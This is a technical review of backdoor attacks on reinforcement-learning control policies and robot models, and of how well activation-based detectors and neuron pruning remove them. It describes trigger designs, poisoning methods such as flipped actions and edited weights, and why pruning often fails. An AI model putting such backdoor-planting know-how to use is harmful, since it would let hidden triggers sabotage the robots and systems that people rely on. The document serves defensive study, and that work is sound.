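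The experiments used MiniGrid, a simple grid world in which the agent walks to a goal. In this version, adapted by other researchers, a "river" of lava with one gap blocks the way, and there is also a separate row of three lava squares. The positions change every episode, and the agent sees seven squares ahead and three to each side. The trigger was the extra row crossing the river to form a plus sign. During training, the backdoored agent earned a reward similar to the one for reaching the goal if it misbehaved when it saw the plus sign, and it learned to walk into the lava.

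Vyas and colleagues trained one benign and one backdoored agent for 60 million frames with PPO, a common algorithm that trains an actor and a critic together. Both agents succeeded in about 95% of 1,000 episodes without the trigger. The researchers then recorded the activations of the actor's 256 neurons in 1,000 episodes with the goal in view (3,682 samples) and 1,000 with the trigger in view (3,219 samples).

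A Mann-Whitney test compared each neuron's activations on trigger samples with its activations on goal samples. The test takes every pair of one trigger sample and one goal sample and counts how often the trigger sample has the higher activation. If the two sets did not differ, this would happen in about half the pairs. Many neurons responded significantly more strongly to either the trigger or the goal, while others showed no significant difference.

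With this many samples, even a small difference in activation can be statistically significant. If the samples were independent, a neuron would pass at the 0.05 level if the trigger activation was higher in 51.4% of the pairs. The real threshold is less certain because several samples come from the same episode. Vyas and colleagues' plots include neurons that pass the test although their activations in the two situations barely differ. Among 256 neurons, about 13 would pass by chance.

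#### The detector

The detector needs no triggered data. Vyas and colleagues recorded activations in 10,000 clean episodes and set a low and a high cut-off for each neuron, for example the 2nd and 98th percentiles of its clean values. The detector counts the activations that fall outside their neuron's cut-offs and flags the episode if the count passes a threshold. Vyas and colleagues combined three low and three high percentiles to make nine detectors and tried 80 thresholds on each.

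The best detector, with cut-offs at 2% and 98%, caught 92% of triggered episodes and wrongly flagged 3% of clean ones. Its F1 score, which combines the share of triggered episodes caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.94. That score is consistent with a test on equal numbers of clean and triggered episodes. If only one episode in 100 contained a trigger, about three of every four alarms would be false.

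Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. The highest AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen triggered episode above a randomly chosen clean one, is 0.96 in the introduction and 0.98 in the results. The activation analysis covers 256 neurons, but the description of the detector gives the number as 64 in one place and 256 in another. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors*, the team's summary on the research blog Bentham's Gaze, describes a 256-neuron network and reports an F1 score above 93%. These inconsistencies don't change the main result, but they make exact replication harder.

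#### Response without necessity

Vyas and colleagues did not delete any neurons, so they could not tell which ones the backdoor needs. The views they compared, one with the goal and one with the lava cross, also differ in more than the trigger, so some neurons may be responding to the goal or to the extra lava rather than to the trigger. A closer comparison would use the same grid twice, with the extra row moved one square the second time so that it no longer forms a cross. Running the test on the benign agent as well would show how much of the difference is unrelated to the backdoor.

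Some neurons' activations may also differ because the agent is about to take a different action. A neuron close to the output will activate differently when the agent turns towards the goal than when it steps forward into lava, whatever caused the decision. Deleting that neuron might damage the agent's ability to walk in general.

None of this matters much for a detector, which needs only a reliable sign that something is wrong. Later work applies run-time detection to far larger policies. *TMT* (2026), for example, is a detector for robot policies that take camera images and written instructions, and was tested on tasks it had not seen. In backdoored policies of this kind, *When Attention Betrays* (2026) found that the early layers kept normal features while attention in the deeper layers shifted to the trigger. Both papers concern response to the trigger, and a defender who wants to prune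 also needs the other two conditions to hold.

### Evidence that trigger neurons can exist

In *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025), Vyas, Caron and colleagues edited the weights of trained policies to plant a backdoor confined to one neuron per layer. A policy network can therefore contain neurons that exist for the trigger. But the attacker chose where to put this backdoor, so the result doesn't show where one forms when a policy learns from poisoned data. The same caution applies to *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), which reports attacks that make dormant neurons in AI agents carry a backdoor while preserving normal behaviour.

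The best evidence from data poisoning in a network of suitable size comes from a classifier. In *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) trained a fully connected network to separate harmless from malicious network traffic. It had 121 inputs, three hidden layers and about 10,500 weights, roughly a seventh as many as the usual Half-Cheetah actor has. The trigger set one input, a packet's maximum time-to-live, to 66, while its values in clean traffic ranged from 62 to 64. They poisoned 1% of the data and labelled the triggered malicious traffic as harmless.

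They then compared which connections the network used for triggered and for clean traffic. They set to zero the connections from the trigger's input that the network typically used for triggered traffic. The network had recognised only 5.2% of malicious traffic carrying the trigger, but after this change it recognised 90.9%, and its accuracy on clean traffic stayed at 99.3%. The method gave a similar result for a second trigger that used two inputs, without any retraining.

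This is a causal test, and removing the backdoor barely affected normal behaviour. But Høyheim and colleagues removed connections rather than neurons, and a first-layer neuron that loses its connection to one input can still use the other 120. Their result suggests that the backdoor had its own connections, which is possible even if it shared every neuron with normal behaviour.

Their trigger also used an input the classifier didn't need. BAFFLE puts its trigger in velocity readings, which a robot needs to run. Cutting the connections from those readings would probably remove much of the policy's ability to balance along with the trigger. The method also requires data that contain the trigger, which a defender with only clean episodes lacks.

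### Evidence that backdoors share neurons

The clearest case of pruning failing to isolate a backdoor comes from spiking neural networks, whose neurons send discrete pulses over time instead of continuous values. In *Temporal Poisoning*, Riaño, Picek and colleagues (2026) trained such networks on recordings from cameras that register changes in brightness. The trigger changed only the timing of the recorded events. The attack was also clean-label, meaning that the attacker altered only samples from the target class and left every label correct.

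Riaño and colleagues ran the pruning stage of fine-pruning on two network types and three datasets, with three training runs for each of the six combinations. They pruned the last spiking layer before the output, using firing rate as the measure of activity, and stopped once clean accuracy had fallen by four percentage points. ASR did not change in three of the six combinations. In the others it fell by 12, 25 and 28 points, but the 28-point drop had a standard error of 27 points, so one or two training runs may account for most of it.

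Riaño and colleagues conclude that the trigger had to use the same neurons as the clean samples. This is plausible, but they did not measure the overlap. Their procedure deletes the least active neurons first, so the result shows only that the backdoor did not depend mainly on those neurons. It could still have used neurons that fire often on clean data without contributing anything useful. Such neurons would be trigger neurons by the definition used here, but a procedure that ranks neurons by firing rate would prune them late. Riaño and colleagues also left out the training stage that normally follows pruning, although they did not expect it to remove the backdoor.

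Among attacks on policies, the most similar is the racing-game attack of Kalra and colleagues, which also left the recorded actions unchanged. BAFFLE changes the actions, so the link between trigger and behaviour conflicts with what the network learns from clean data. The network might therefore represent the two separately, but no one seems to have compared them.

Language models provide some direct evidence that triggers and normal behavior share components. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) studied triggers that make a model switch languages, and found that some of the attention heads involved also handle ordinary French and German. *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023) took a toy model with 338,000 parameters and replaced the output of one part at a time with its average. Doing this to the fully connected layers stopped the backdoor,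 but doing it to the first attention layer left the model unable to produce coherent text. Because the experiment replaced the output of whole layers, it doesn't show whether individual neurons within them were shared.

### What small size changes

The usual argument that small networks share neurons between the normal task and the backdoor is that they have little spare capacity. If the normal task needs most of a Half-Cheetah actor's 512 hidden neurons, the backdoor has to use neurons that the normal task also uses.

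The kind of trigger matters too, particularly in the first layer. A first-layer ReLU neuron is active when a weighted sum of the readings, plus its bias, is above zero. Suppose a triggered state s′ is a weighted average of clean states, with weights λ_i that are never negative and add up to 1. Then

$$w^\top s' + b = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(w^\top s_i + b) \le \max_i\,(w^\top s_i + b)$$

so if the neuron is active on s′, it is also active on at least one of those clean states. BAFFLE sets three velocities to their medians, which lie in the middle of the data, so many of its triggered states are probably averages of clean ones. No first-layer neuron could respond to such a state and stay silent on all clean data. A neuron that reads only one of the three velocities would be active on at least half of the clean states if it is active at the median.

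Zhao and colleagues' trigger, by contrast, raises one reading without raising those that normally move with it. Averaging clean states may never produce that combination. If so, a single first-layer neuron could respond only to the trigger. Against BAFFLE, it makes more sense to search for silent neurons in the second layer, where a neuron can combine the outputs of many first-layer neurons and so respond to a much narrower set of states. No one has checked this geometric argument on a trained policy. It also concerns only whether neurons are silent on clean data, and a neuron that isn't silent may still be dispensable.

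A backdoor may not need to share neurons with the normal task, because small policies often have more spare capacity than their size suggests. Sokar and colleagues found dormant neurons even in actors of this size, and a backdoor could use them without disrupting the policy's normal behavior.

It is less clear whether training puts the trigger in dormant neurons. A silent neuron gets no gradient, so training cannot recruit it unless the trigger already activates it at least slightly. Timing may also matter. In a poisoned dataset, the triggered steps are present from the start of training, before many neurons have gone dormant, so the network may build the trigger into neurons that are still learning to control the robot. If the attacker starts from a finished policy, as in the attack of Dai and colleagues, any dormant neurons already exist. Two policies of the same size with the same trigger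 could therefore differ in how much the trigger shares neurons with normal control.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have deleted neurons one by one from a small poisoned control policy and measured both ASR and clean return. The ablation study by Dai and colleagues removed components of their attack rather than neurons from the policy.

*FlipVLA* (2026) reports a causal test on a large robot policy whose stored weights an attacker had altered. The test restored selected activations to the values that the original model produced on the same triggered inputs. Restoring one set of activations in an early layer cut the average action error from 0.218 to 0.003, so the attack depended almost entirely on that set. The test covered whole groups of activations and required the original model. It did not check whether normal behaviour needs the same activations, so it does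 not show whether a defender can delete them.

The nearest deletion test on a control system is in *When the World Lies* (Riaño, Abad and colleagues, 2026). The paper puts the backdoor in a world model, a network that predicts how the environment will respond to an action. The user then trains a new actor on the model's predictions, using only clean data. On a simulated walker, the return was 961 without the trigger and 42 with it. When the trigger was present, every action pointed closely in the attacker's chosen direction.

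A version of adversarial neuron pruning ranked the units by how suspicious they were. After the top 20% were deleted and an actor was trained on the rest, the clean return was 920 and none of the triggered actions matched the attacker's direction. By clean return and attack success rate (ASR), the deleted units look like trigger neurons, at least as a group. But the return under the trigger was 22, lower than before pruning. Clean world models kept most of their performance under the same trigger, so part of the backdoor had survived in a form that ASR does not measure. Deleting only 10% of the units gave a lower clean return, 564, so the figures also vary a good deal from one run to the next.

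Pruning worked less well when a planner, rather than an actor, chose the actions. Deleting 80% of the units reduced the share of triggered steps matching the attacker's action from 95% to 23%, but the success rate on clean tasks fell from 78% to 32%. Riaño and colleagues argue that the backdoor lies in how the model's predictions unfold over time rather than in a small group of neurons. As with the spiking networks, this explanation was not tested neuron by neuron.

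A small actor would be much easier to study. Testing each of the 512 neurons in a Half-Cheetah policy over 100 episodes of 1,000 steps takes about 51 million simulator steps, fewer than the 60 million frames used in training for the MiniGrid study. Measuring ASR adds little computation, because it only requires running recorded states, with the trigger inserted, through each edited network. Testing pairs and larger groups of neurons would take longer, since there are 130,816 possible pairs, but a researcher could screen them by ASR alone and measure clean return only for edits that weaken the attack.

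## How deleting a neuron changes continuous actions and return

Even without such an experiment, a defender can calculate exactly how deleting a neuron changes the policy's action in any recorded state. Predicting the change in return is much harder, because each altered action changes which states come next.

### The change in a single action

Let h be the activations of the last hidden layer, W the weights from that layer to the outputs, and b the output biases. The network computes one number for each motor:

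$$u = W h + b$$

Each column of W holds the weights that leave one neuron. Deleting neuron i sets h_i to zero and leaves the rest of the sum alone, so the outputs shift by

$$\Delta u = -\,W_{:,i}\,h_i$$

where W_{:,i} is column i. The size of the shift varies from state to state with h_i, and it is zero whenever the neuron is silent.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.5 and its weight to the knee motor is 0.3. Deleting the neuron lowers the knee command by 0.15. In a policy with discrete actions, a shift of that size in one action's score would not change which action scores highest if the top score were 2.0 above the next.

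When a defender deletes several neurons, the resulting shifts in a motor command add up. If deleting each of sixty neurons shifts a command by 0.15, deleting them all would shift it by 9 if every shift had the same sign, and typically by about 1.2 if the signs were random. Motor commands usually run from −1 to 1, so even 1.2 is a large error.

A neuron in the first hidden layer affects the motors only through the second layer. Deleting it changes the input of each second-layer neuron j by v_{ji}h_i, where v_{ji} is the weight between them. A ReLU can pass on at most that much, so the command for motor k shifts by at most

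$$|h_i| \sum_j |W_{kj}|\,|v_{ji}|$$

The real shift is usually smaller, because some terms cancel and some second-layer neurons are inactive. *Deep neuroethology of a virtual rodent* (2019) found that silencing neurons in the policy layers of a simulated rat's network disturbed its movement more than silencing neurons in the network's core.

Many actors also pass u through the tanh function, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Tanh is steepest at zero and nearly flat near its limits, so it damps shifts in commands that are already close to full power. A shift of −0.15 changes the command from 0 to −0.149 if u is 0, but only from 0.964 to 0.952 if u is 2. The damping disappears if the defender deletes enough neurons to move u off the flat part of the curve. A total shift of −1.5 from u = 2 cuts the command from 0.964 to 0.462.

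### Replacing a neuron with its average

Setting a neuron to zero is a poor choice if the neuron is usually active. The defender can instead fix it at its mean activation on clean data, μ_i. This is called mean replacement, and it needs only a change to the output biases:

$$b' = b + W_{:,i}\,\mu_i$$

The command for motor k then shifts by −W_{ki}(h_i − μ_i), which averages zero over the clean data. What remains is the variation around the mean. If σ_i² is the variance of the activation, the average squared shift is

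$$W_{ki}^2\,(\mu_i^2 + \sigma_i^2) \ \text{with zeroing}, \qquad W_{ki}^2\,\sigma_i^2 \ \text{with mean replacement}$$

Replacing a deleted neuron with its mean activation reduces the typical shift from 0.153 to 0.03 for a neuron with a mean of 0.5, a standard deviation of 0.1 and a weight of 0.3. *Variance-Based Pruning for Accelerating and Compressing Trained Networks* (Berisha, Mehnert and Condurache, 2025) therefore deletes the neurons with the lowest variance. In DeiT-Base, an image classifier, removing 20% of the hidden neurons in the fully connected layers kept 99% of the accuracy without further training, and removing 55% kept 70%. A control policy might do worse because it lacks a classifier's margin.

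Replacing a neuron's activation with its mean doesn't always do less damage than setting it to zero. *Detecting Dead Weights and Units in Neural Networks* (2018) predicted that it would, but *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that zeroing did significantly less damage in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. One possible reason is that the mean can be a value the neuron rarely takes, which later layers have not learned to handle. This would not apply to the last hidden layer of an actor, because the actor's outputs before tanh are a weighted sum of that layer's activations. Replacing an activation there with its mean causes a smaller average squared shift in those outputs than replacing it with any other constant.

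*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) includes a more general proof that the mean is the best constant. One condition is that the gradient of the loss with respect to the neuron's activation averages to zero. This condition holds exactly if the defender measures action error against the received policy's own outputs, because the error starts at zero. The proof covers the loss on the recorded samples but not return.

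Mean replacement helps little with neurons that are active only in rare states. The stumble neuron from the earlier example outputs 2.0 on 0.5% of steps and zero otherwise, so its mean is 0.01. If its output weight is 0.3, zeroing the neuron shifts the command by 0.6 during a stumble, and mean replacement shifts it by 0.597.

Fixing a neuron near its normal value preserves the normal behaviour and stops the trigger from changing it. This should help more against a trigger that switches the neuron off, because zeroing the neuron would have the same effect as the trigger. No one seems to have tested this on a backdoored policy.

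### How errors build up over an episode

If the policy tends to correct errors in the robot's posture, part of the old error remains at each step while the damaged network adds a new one. Let e_t be the gap at step t between the robot's state and the state the original policy would have reached. Suppose 95% of the gap survives each step and the deletion adds 0.02:

$$e_{t+1} = 0.95\,e_t + 0.02$$

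The gap starts at zero and levels off at 0.4, twenty times the one-step error. At 0.4, the 5% that the policy corrects each step equals the 0.02 that the deletion adds (0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02). The gap reaches half that level after about 14 steps and 90% of it after about 45.

Errors that change sign partly cancel. If the added error is random, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.02, the gap settles at a typical size of about 0.064, roughly three times the one-step error. The constant part of the shift accumulates in full, so it is worth removing with mean replacement. But the remaining shift isn't fully random. A walking robot repeats the same postures, so a neuron may be above its mean for many consecutive steps.

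The example also assumes that the policy still corrects 5% of the gap after the deletion. Suppose a robot's tilt x follows x_{t+1} = 1.1x_t + u_t, and the policy outputs u_t = −0.15x_t, so the tilt shrinks by 5% per step. If the deletion removes two-thirds of that correction, the policy outputs only −0.05x_t, and the tilt grows by 5% per step.

This damage is hard to detect on clean data. If the recorded tilt never exceeds 0.01, the action error never exceeds 0.001. But if a push tilts the robot by 0.01, the tilt grows to about 1.3 after 100 steps, whereas the original policy would have reduced it to almost nothing. Mean replacement doesn't help, because the average tilt is zero and so is the average correction.

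*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that small errors can also compound in policies that learn by imitation. It constructs control problems in which the system is stable both under the expert's control and without any control. Smooth, deterministic imitators can closely match the expert in the states the expert visits. But for any method of training them, there is such a problem where the error during execution grows at least as fast as 1.05 to the power of the episode length, up to a ceiling.

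A pruned policy is also an approximate copy of another policy, so low action error on clean episodes is weak evidence that it will work. However, Simchowitz and colleagues' result covers worst cases, and a pruned policy keeps most of the original network. They also show that behavioural cloning avoids the problem if the expert's data are spread widely enough around the usual path. By analogy, a defender should also check action error on the recovery states collected for scoring neurons.

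### Why a robot can absorb errors and then fall

A hopping robot can correct a small lean at its next landing. If the lean is too large, the motors reach their maximum torque before they can bring the body back, and the lean grows until the robot falls. The ratio of the lean after a step to the lean before it is therefore below 1 near the normal gait and above 1 beyond some threshold.

This makes the return very sensitive to small differences in error. In the 0.95 example, suppose the robot falls once the gap exceeds 0.3. If each step adds 0.02, the robot falls on step 28. If each step adds 0.014, the gap levels off at 0.28, so the robot finishes all 1,000 steps. A good Hopper policy earns about 3.6 per step, so the first robot would collect about 100 and the second up to 3,600.

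A defender who prunes gradually may lose no return over many deletions and then lose most of it at once. Some episodes will cross the threshold before others because their starting positions differ.

*Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations* (Ayabe, Otomo and colleagues, 2024) measured how errors in motor commands affect return. To imitate a faulty motor, each joint's torque was scaled up or down by as much as 30%, and the scaling stayed fixed for the whole episode. A command of 0.5 could therefore be wrong by up to 0.15. The figures below are for TD3+BC, an offline algorithm, trained on expert recordings and tested for 1,000 episodes per condition.

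| Robot | No error | Random scaling | Worst scaling found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,597 ± 93 | 2,027 ± 1,394 | 424 ± 78 |
| Half-Cheetah | 11,713 ± 421 | 9,034 ± 2,337 | 1,227 ± 999 |

The standard deviation, shown after each ±, rose from 93 to 1,394 on Hopper under random scaling. This is consistent with a robot that often either finishes the episode or falls early. For example, if half the episodes scored 3,600 and the other half 400, the average would be 2,000 and the standard deviation 1,600. Half-Cheetah lost 23% of its return under random scaling, compared with 44% for Hopper.

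The worst scaling stayed within the same 30% limit but reduced the return by about 90% on both robots. The return depends heavily on how errors combine across the joints, so two deletions with the same average action error could have very different effects.

The loss also depends on the training data. Under the worst scaling, the Half-Cheetah policy trained on expert data kept 10% of its return, while one trained on recordings of a mediocre policy kept 62%, though its original return was only 5,739. Ayabe and colleagues attribute this to the wider range of states and actions in the mediocre recordings. If the same holds for pruning, the most skilled policies may be the easiest to damage. But deleting neurons causes errors that vary with the state, so the size of these losses can't be applied directly to pruning.

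### A bound on the lost return

A defender without a simulator might hope to calculate a limit on the loss. The usual starting point is the performance difference lemma, a result from Kakade and Langford (2002). It uses the discounted return J, in which a reward t steps ahead counts γ^t times its value, with γ slightly below 1. Let π be the original policy and π′ the pruned one. In the form given in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022), with the sign reversed to give a loss, the lemma is

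$$J(\pi) - J(\pi') = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d'}\left[\int Q^{\pi}(s,a)\,\big(\pi(a|s)-\pi'(a|s)\big)\,da\right]$$

Here d′ is the distribution of states that the pruned policy visits, with later steps counting less. Q^π(s,a) is the discounted return from taking action a in state s and then following the original policy. The lemma compares the two policies' choices of action at each state the pruned policy reaches and adds up the differences.

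The bound follows in three steps:

1. If every reward lies between 0 and r_max, then Q^π lies between 0 and r_max/(1−γ), because that is what the maximum reward on every step adds up to.
2. The total variation distance D_TV between two distributions is half the total absolute difference between their densities. If a quantity lies between 0 and M, switching from one distribution to the other changes its average by at most M times D_TV.
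3. The integral is therefore at most r_max/(1−γ) times D_TV. Taking the largest D_TV over all states gives

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi') \le \frac{r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_s D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\,\pi'(\cdot|s)\big)$$

Many policies draw actions from a Gaussian distribution whose mean is the network's output. If a deletion moves the mean by Δ and leaves the standard deviation σ unchanged, then D_TV is about 0.4Δ/σ for small shifts. With γ = 0.99 and r_max = 1, the maximum return is 100 and the factor multiplying D_TV is 10,000. The table uses σ = 0.2 and one motor.

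| Shift in the mean | D_TV | Bound on the loss (maximum return 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 20 |
| 0.005 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 200 |
| 0.15 | 0.29 | 2,900 |

A bound above 100 is uninformative, because no policy can lose more than the whole return. The bound reaches 100 at a shift of about 0.005, which is one-thirtieth of the shift in the knee example. When all six motors shift, a smaller shift in each is enough, and a shift of 0.001 in every command already gives a bound of about 49.

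The bound is so loose because it treats each changed action as if it replaced a perfect action with one that loses all future reward. It is even looser if the policy always outputs the mean action without noise, as many do once training ends. Any change to the action then makes D_TV equal to 1, so even a tiny shift gives a bound of 10,000. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, by Vyas and colleagues, gives a related bound for pruned policies. However, its coefficient sums over every hidden neuron and its proof sets one input's weights to zero, so it appears to describe masking a sensor reading rather than deleting a neuron.

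Tighter bounds need information that the defender may not have. *Muesli* (2021) includes a standard bound with two parts. The first estimates the change in return from how much better or worse each action is than the original policy's average. The second is a penalty that grows with the square of D_TV. If no action is more than 5 better or worse than average, the penalty is about 0.8 for a D_TV of 0.001 and about 79 for a D_TV of 0.01. To use this bound, the defender would need a reliable critic, but a critic trained on a poisoned file overestimates the value of the attacker's actions.

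Simchowitz and colleagues give another bound that works for policies without noise. It applies if the edited policy keeps the system stable and the cost on each step changes gradually with the state and action. Suppose 95% of an error survives each step and the policy's action never changes by more than its input does. With the smallest value for the bound's remaining constant, the extra cost is at most 60 times the total action error. For an error of 0.001 on each of 1,000 steps, the extra cost is then at most 60 out of a possible 1,000.

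That guarantee would be useful, but the defender would first have to show that the pruned policy still keeps the robot stable. As in the tilt example, deleting neurons can destroy that stability while barely changing the actions on clean data. Robots that hit the ground at every step are also unlikely to meet the smoothness conditions.

Results from one task may not carry over to another, even with the same network design, so the defender has to run the edited policy and measure its return. In *How Do You Act?*, Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020) set groups of neurons to zero in actors with two hidden layers. Small deletions in the second layer sharply reduced the return on two tasks with a moving cart, but the policy for a pendulum task tolerated the loss of up to a third of that layer.

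## What pruning experiments on control policies have found

Few researchers have pruned a backdoored control policy and then measured both how well the attack still worked and how well the policy still performed. The most direct test comes from Dai and colleagues, who tried several defences against their own attack on Decision Transformers. Some evidence also comes from larger robot models and from agents pruned during training for reasons unrelated to backdoors.

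### Pruning a backdoored Decision Transformer

Dai and colleagues pruned policies for Hopper, Half-Cheetah and Walker2D. The trigger changed three sensor readings, and the target action was the maximum value on every motor. Before pruning, the attack success rate (ASR) was 1.000, so the trigger worked every time.

Dai and colleagues chose which neurons to delete in two ways. Activation-based pruning compares each neuron's activation on clean and triggered inputs and deletes the neurons whose activations change most. Magnitude-based pruning adds up the absolute values of each neuron's weights and deletes the neurons with the smallest totals. Both methods differ from fine-pruning, which ranks neurons by their average activation on clean data. Dai and colleagues describe no training after the deletions.

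The activation-based method needs triggered inputs, so a defender with only clean episodes couldn't use it. Its results suggest how well pruning might work for a defender who had already found the trigger.

Dai and colleagues pruned 1% to 20% of the neurons. A standard Decision Transformer of this size has 1,536 hidden neurons in its fully connected parts, so if they pruned those, they removed between 15 and 307. The table gives averages over the three robots. The percentages in brackets are the change in benign task performance (BTP) relative to its value before pruning.

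| Neurons pruned | ASR after activation-based pruning | BTP before and after | ASR after magnitude-based pruning | BTP before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.920 | 0.847 → 0.674 (−20%) | 1.000 | 0.836 → 0.663 (−21%) |
| 2% | 0.667 | 0.882 → 0.760 (−14%) | 1.000 | 0.865 → 0.804 (−7%) |
| 3% | 0.667 | 0.846 → 0.584 (−31%) | 1.000 | 0.870 → 0.579 (−33%) |
| 4% | 0.667 | 0.850 → 0.483 (−43%) | 1.000 | 0.845 → 0.451 (−47%) |
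| 5% | 0.573 | 0.628 → 0.407 (−35%) | 1.000 | 0.782 → 0.503 (−36%) |
| 10% | 0.573 | 0.717 → 0.438 (−39%) | 1.000 | 0.817 → 0.558 (−32%) |
| 15% | 0.440 | 0.687 → 0.210 (−69%) | 1.000 | 0.807 → 0.344 (−57%) |
| 20% | 0.333 | 0.723 → 0.379 (−48%) | 1.000 | 0.802 → 0.290 (−64%) |

Deleting the neurons that responded most to the trigger weakened the attack but also made the policies much worse at their tasks. With 20% of neurons deleted, the trigger still worked a third of the time and the policies had lost about half of their BTP. Magnitude-based pruning did not reduce ASR, even when it removed 64% of BTP.

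Only one of the sixteen settings, magnitude-based pruning at 2%, reduced BTP by less than 10%, and it did not weaken the attack. Liu and colleagues stopped pruning their classifiers once clean accuracy had fallen by about 4%. Applying the same limit to BTP would rule out every setting in the table.

#### Which neurons the backdoor used

Dai and colleagues found that magnitude-based pruning damaged the policies about as much as activation-based pruning did, but the attack success rate fell only when they deleted the neurons that responded to the trigger. General damage was therefore not enough to stop the attack, and the backdoor relied on some of those neurons.

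The loss of BTP suggests that normal behaviour also relied on the pruned neurons. The choice of trigger may be partly responsible. The trigger changed some of the first few readings in each robot's observation, which describe the height and angles of the body. A neuron that measures how far the torso is leaning will respond strongly when the trigger alters that reading, but the robot also needs that neuron to stay upright. Ranking neurons by their response to the trigger therefore puts such neurons near the top, along with any that serve only the backdoor.

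The result is also evidence that this kind of attack doesn't confine its backdoor to neurons the policy wasn't using. Dai and colleagues start from a finished policy, which may already contain dormant neurons. If their attack had placed the backdoor there, activation-based pruning should have removed it with little loss of normal performance. Their training procedure has one loss for the triggered step and another for clean data, but both losses adjust the same weights, so nothing forces the triggered and normal behaviours into different neurons.

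Magnitude-based pruning left the attack success rate (ASR) at exactly 1.000, and one likely reason is that it deletes the smallest neurons first. In the classifiers that Li, Jiang and Yi studied, backdoor filters tended to have larger weights than equally useful clean filters. If the same is true here, pruning would reach the backdoor neurons last.

The other reason is the target action. The standard Decision Transformer passes its outputs through tanh, which is nearly flat close to its limits. If the trigger pushes a motor's output to 4 before tanh, the command is 0.999. If pruning then lowers that output by 2, the command is still 0.964, and the attack would count as successful with a tolerance of 0.05. On an ordinary step, lowering the output by just 0.5 can move the command from 0 to −0.46. Pruning can therefore ruin normal control well before it disables a backdoor whose target is the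 maximum.

A target in the middle of the range wouldn't have this protection. Pruning would probably lower its ASR sooner.

#### How far to trust the numbers

Each figure in the table comes from one random seed and one target action, whereas the main experiments used three of each. This matters because the BTP values before pruning should all be about the same, but they range from 0.628 to 0.882. Dai and colleagues may have planted a new backdoor for each test, or the evaluation may be noisy. In the main experiments, the average BTP after the same attack on the same three robots was 0.93.

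The sixteen starting values have a standard deviation of about 0.07. If the values after pruning are as noisy, the difference between two values has a standard deviation of about 0.10. The drops of 0.122 and 0.061 at 2% pruning could therefore be mostly noise, which would also explain why pruning 1% appeared to cause a larger drop than pruning 2%. From 3% upwards, the drop was at least 0.22 in every setting, which is harder to attribute to noise.

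The averages may also hide large differences between robots. ASR was 0.667 at three successive pruning levels, the average expected if the backdoor had disappeared from one robot and remained fully intact in the other two. The later averages of 0.573, 0.440 and 0.333 would follow if the second robot's ASR then fell to 0.72, 0.32 and zero while the third's stayed at 1.000. Other combinations would give the same averages.

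In another experiment, the backdoor's strength did vary between robots. When Dai and colleagues randomly changed the trigger's values by up to 10%, ASR stayed at 1.000 on Half-Cheetah but fell from 0.980 to 0.777 on Walker2D.

If this reading is right, pruning may have worked reasonably well for one robot, since the backdoor disappeared at 2% and the average loss of BTP was small. For another robot, deleting a fifth of the neurons with full knowledge of the trigger achieved nothing. A surviving backdoor is still dangerous. In a separate test, when Dai and colleagues kept the trigger on for 10 consecutive steps, the return fell to about 2% of normal.

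Dai and colleagues found that further training on clean data worked better than pruning, and that projecting states onto a "safe" subspace removed the backdoor but also nearly all of the policy's skill.

### Why the activations looked normal

Dai and colleagues also tried activation clustering, a detection method that sorts activations into groups and looks for a group that might contain triggered inputs. It correctly identified none of the triggered inputs, so its precision and recall were both 0%.

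To find out why, Dai and colleagues plotted activations from a benign model and a backdoored model using t-SNE, which draws similar activations close together on a flat chart. The two models' activations were almost indistinguishable. The researchers attribute this to a Decision Transformer's input, which mixes states, actions and returns-to-go. These types differ from each other much more than a state with the trigger differs from one without it, so they argue that the larger differences hide the trigger.

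The plot is weak evidence for this explanation because both models processed only clean trajectories. It shows that the backdoored model behaves like a benign one when the trigger is absent, which is what the attack trains it to do. A plot comparing the backdoored model on clean and triggered inputs would test the explanation directly.

Even if the explanation is correct, a defender may still be able to detect the trigger by comparing each state's activation only with those of other states. Suppose that in one direction, activations for states are near 0, those for actions near 10 and those for returns-to-go near −10, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the trigger moves a state's activation to 3, a method that sorts all the inputs together will probably still group it with the other states, even though it is six standard deviations from normal for a state. The defender knows which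 positions in the sequence hold states, so this comparison is easy to make.

Another of their tests suggests that activations can sometimes reveal the trigger. Spectral analysis learns the main patterns in activations on clean data and flags inputs that depart from them. On Half-Cheetah, one threshold caught every triggered input and wrongly flagged 3% of clean ones. The next higher threshold caught none, which suggests that the triggered inputs all departed from normal by a similar amount. The method caught no triggered inputs on Hopper at any threshold and at most 1% on Walker2D. It is too inconsistent to use, but the Half-Cheetah result doesn't fit the claim that differences between input types always hide the trigger.

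The mixture of input types also affects pruning. A Decision Transformer predicts its next action from the position that holds the current state, so in the last transformer layer, a neuron's activation at other positions has no effect on that action. A last-layer neuron that is active mostly on returns-to-go could therefore have a high average activation but contribute almost nothing to control. Fine-pruning would keep this neuron if the defender averaged over all positions, so for this layer it makes more sense to average over state positions only.

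### Larger robot models

Vision-language-action models are policies that take camera images, a written instruction and usually the robot's joint positions, and output movements. In *State Backdoor*, Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) attacked five of these models, using the starting pose of a six-jointed robot arm as the trigger. They poisoned 10% of the training data and reversed the sign of the recorded actions in those samples. On a real arm doing tasks such as picking up a block or opening a drawer, the backdoored models failed in 89.5% to 98.3% of triggered trials, depending on the model and the task.

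Guo and colleagues then pruned between 0% and 10% of the neurons. The attack success rate stayed above 90% at every level, while the success rate on clean tasks fell as they pruned more. They concluded that further pruning would be impractical and that the defence had failed.

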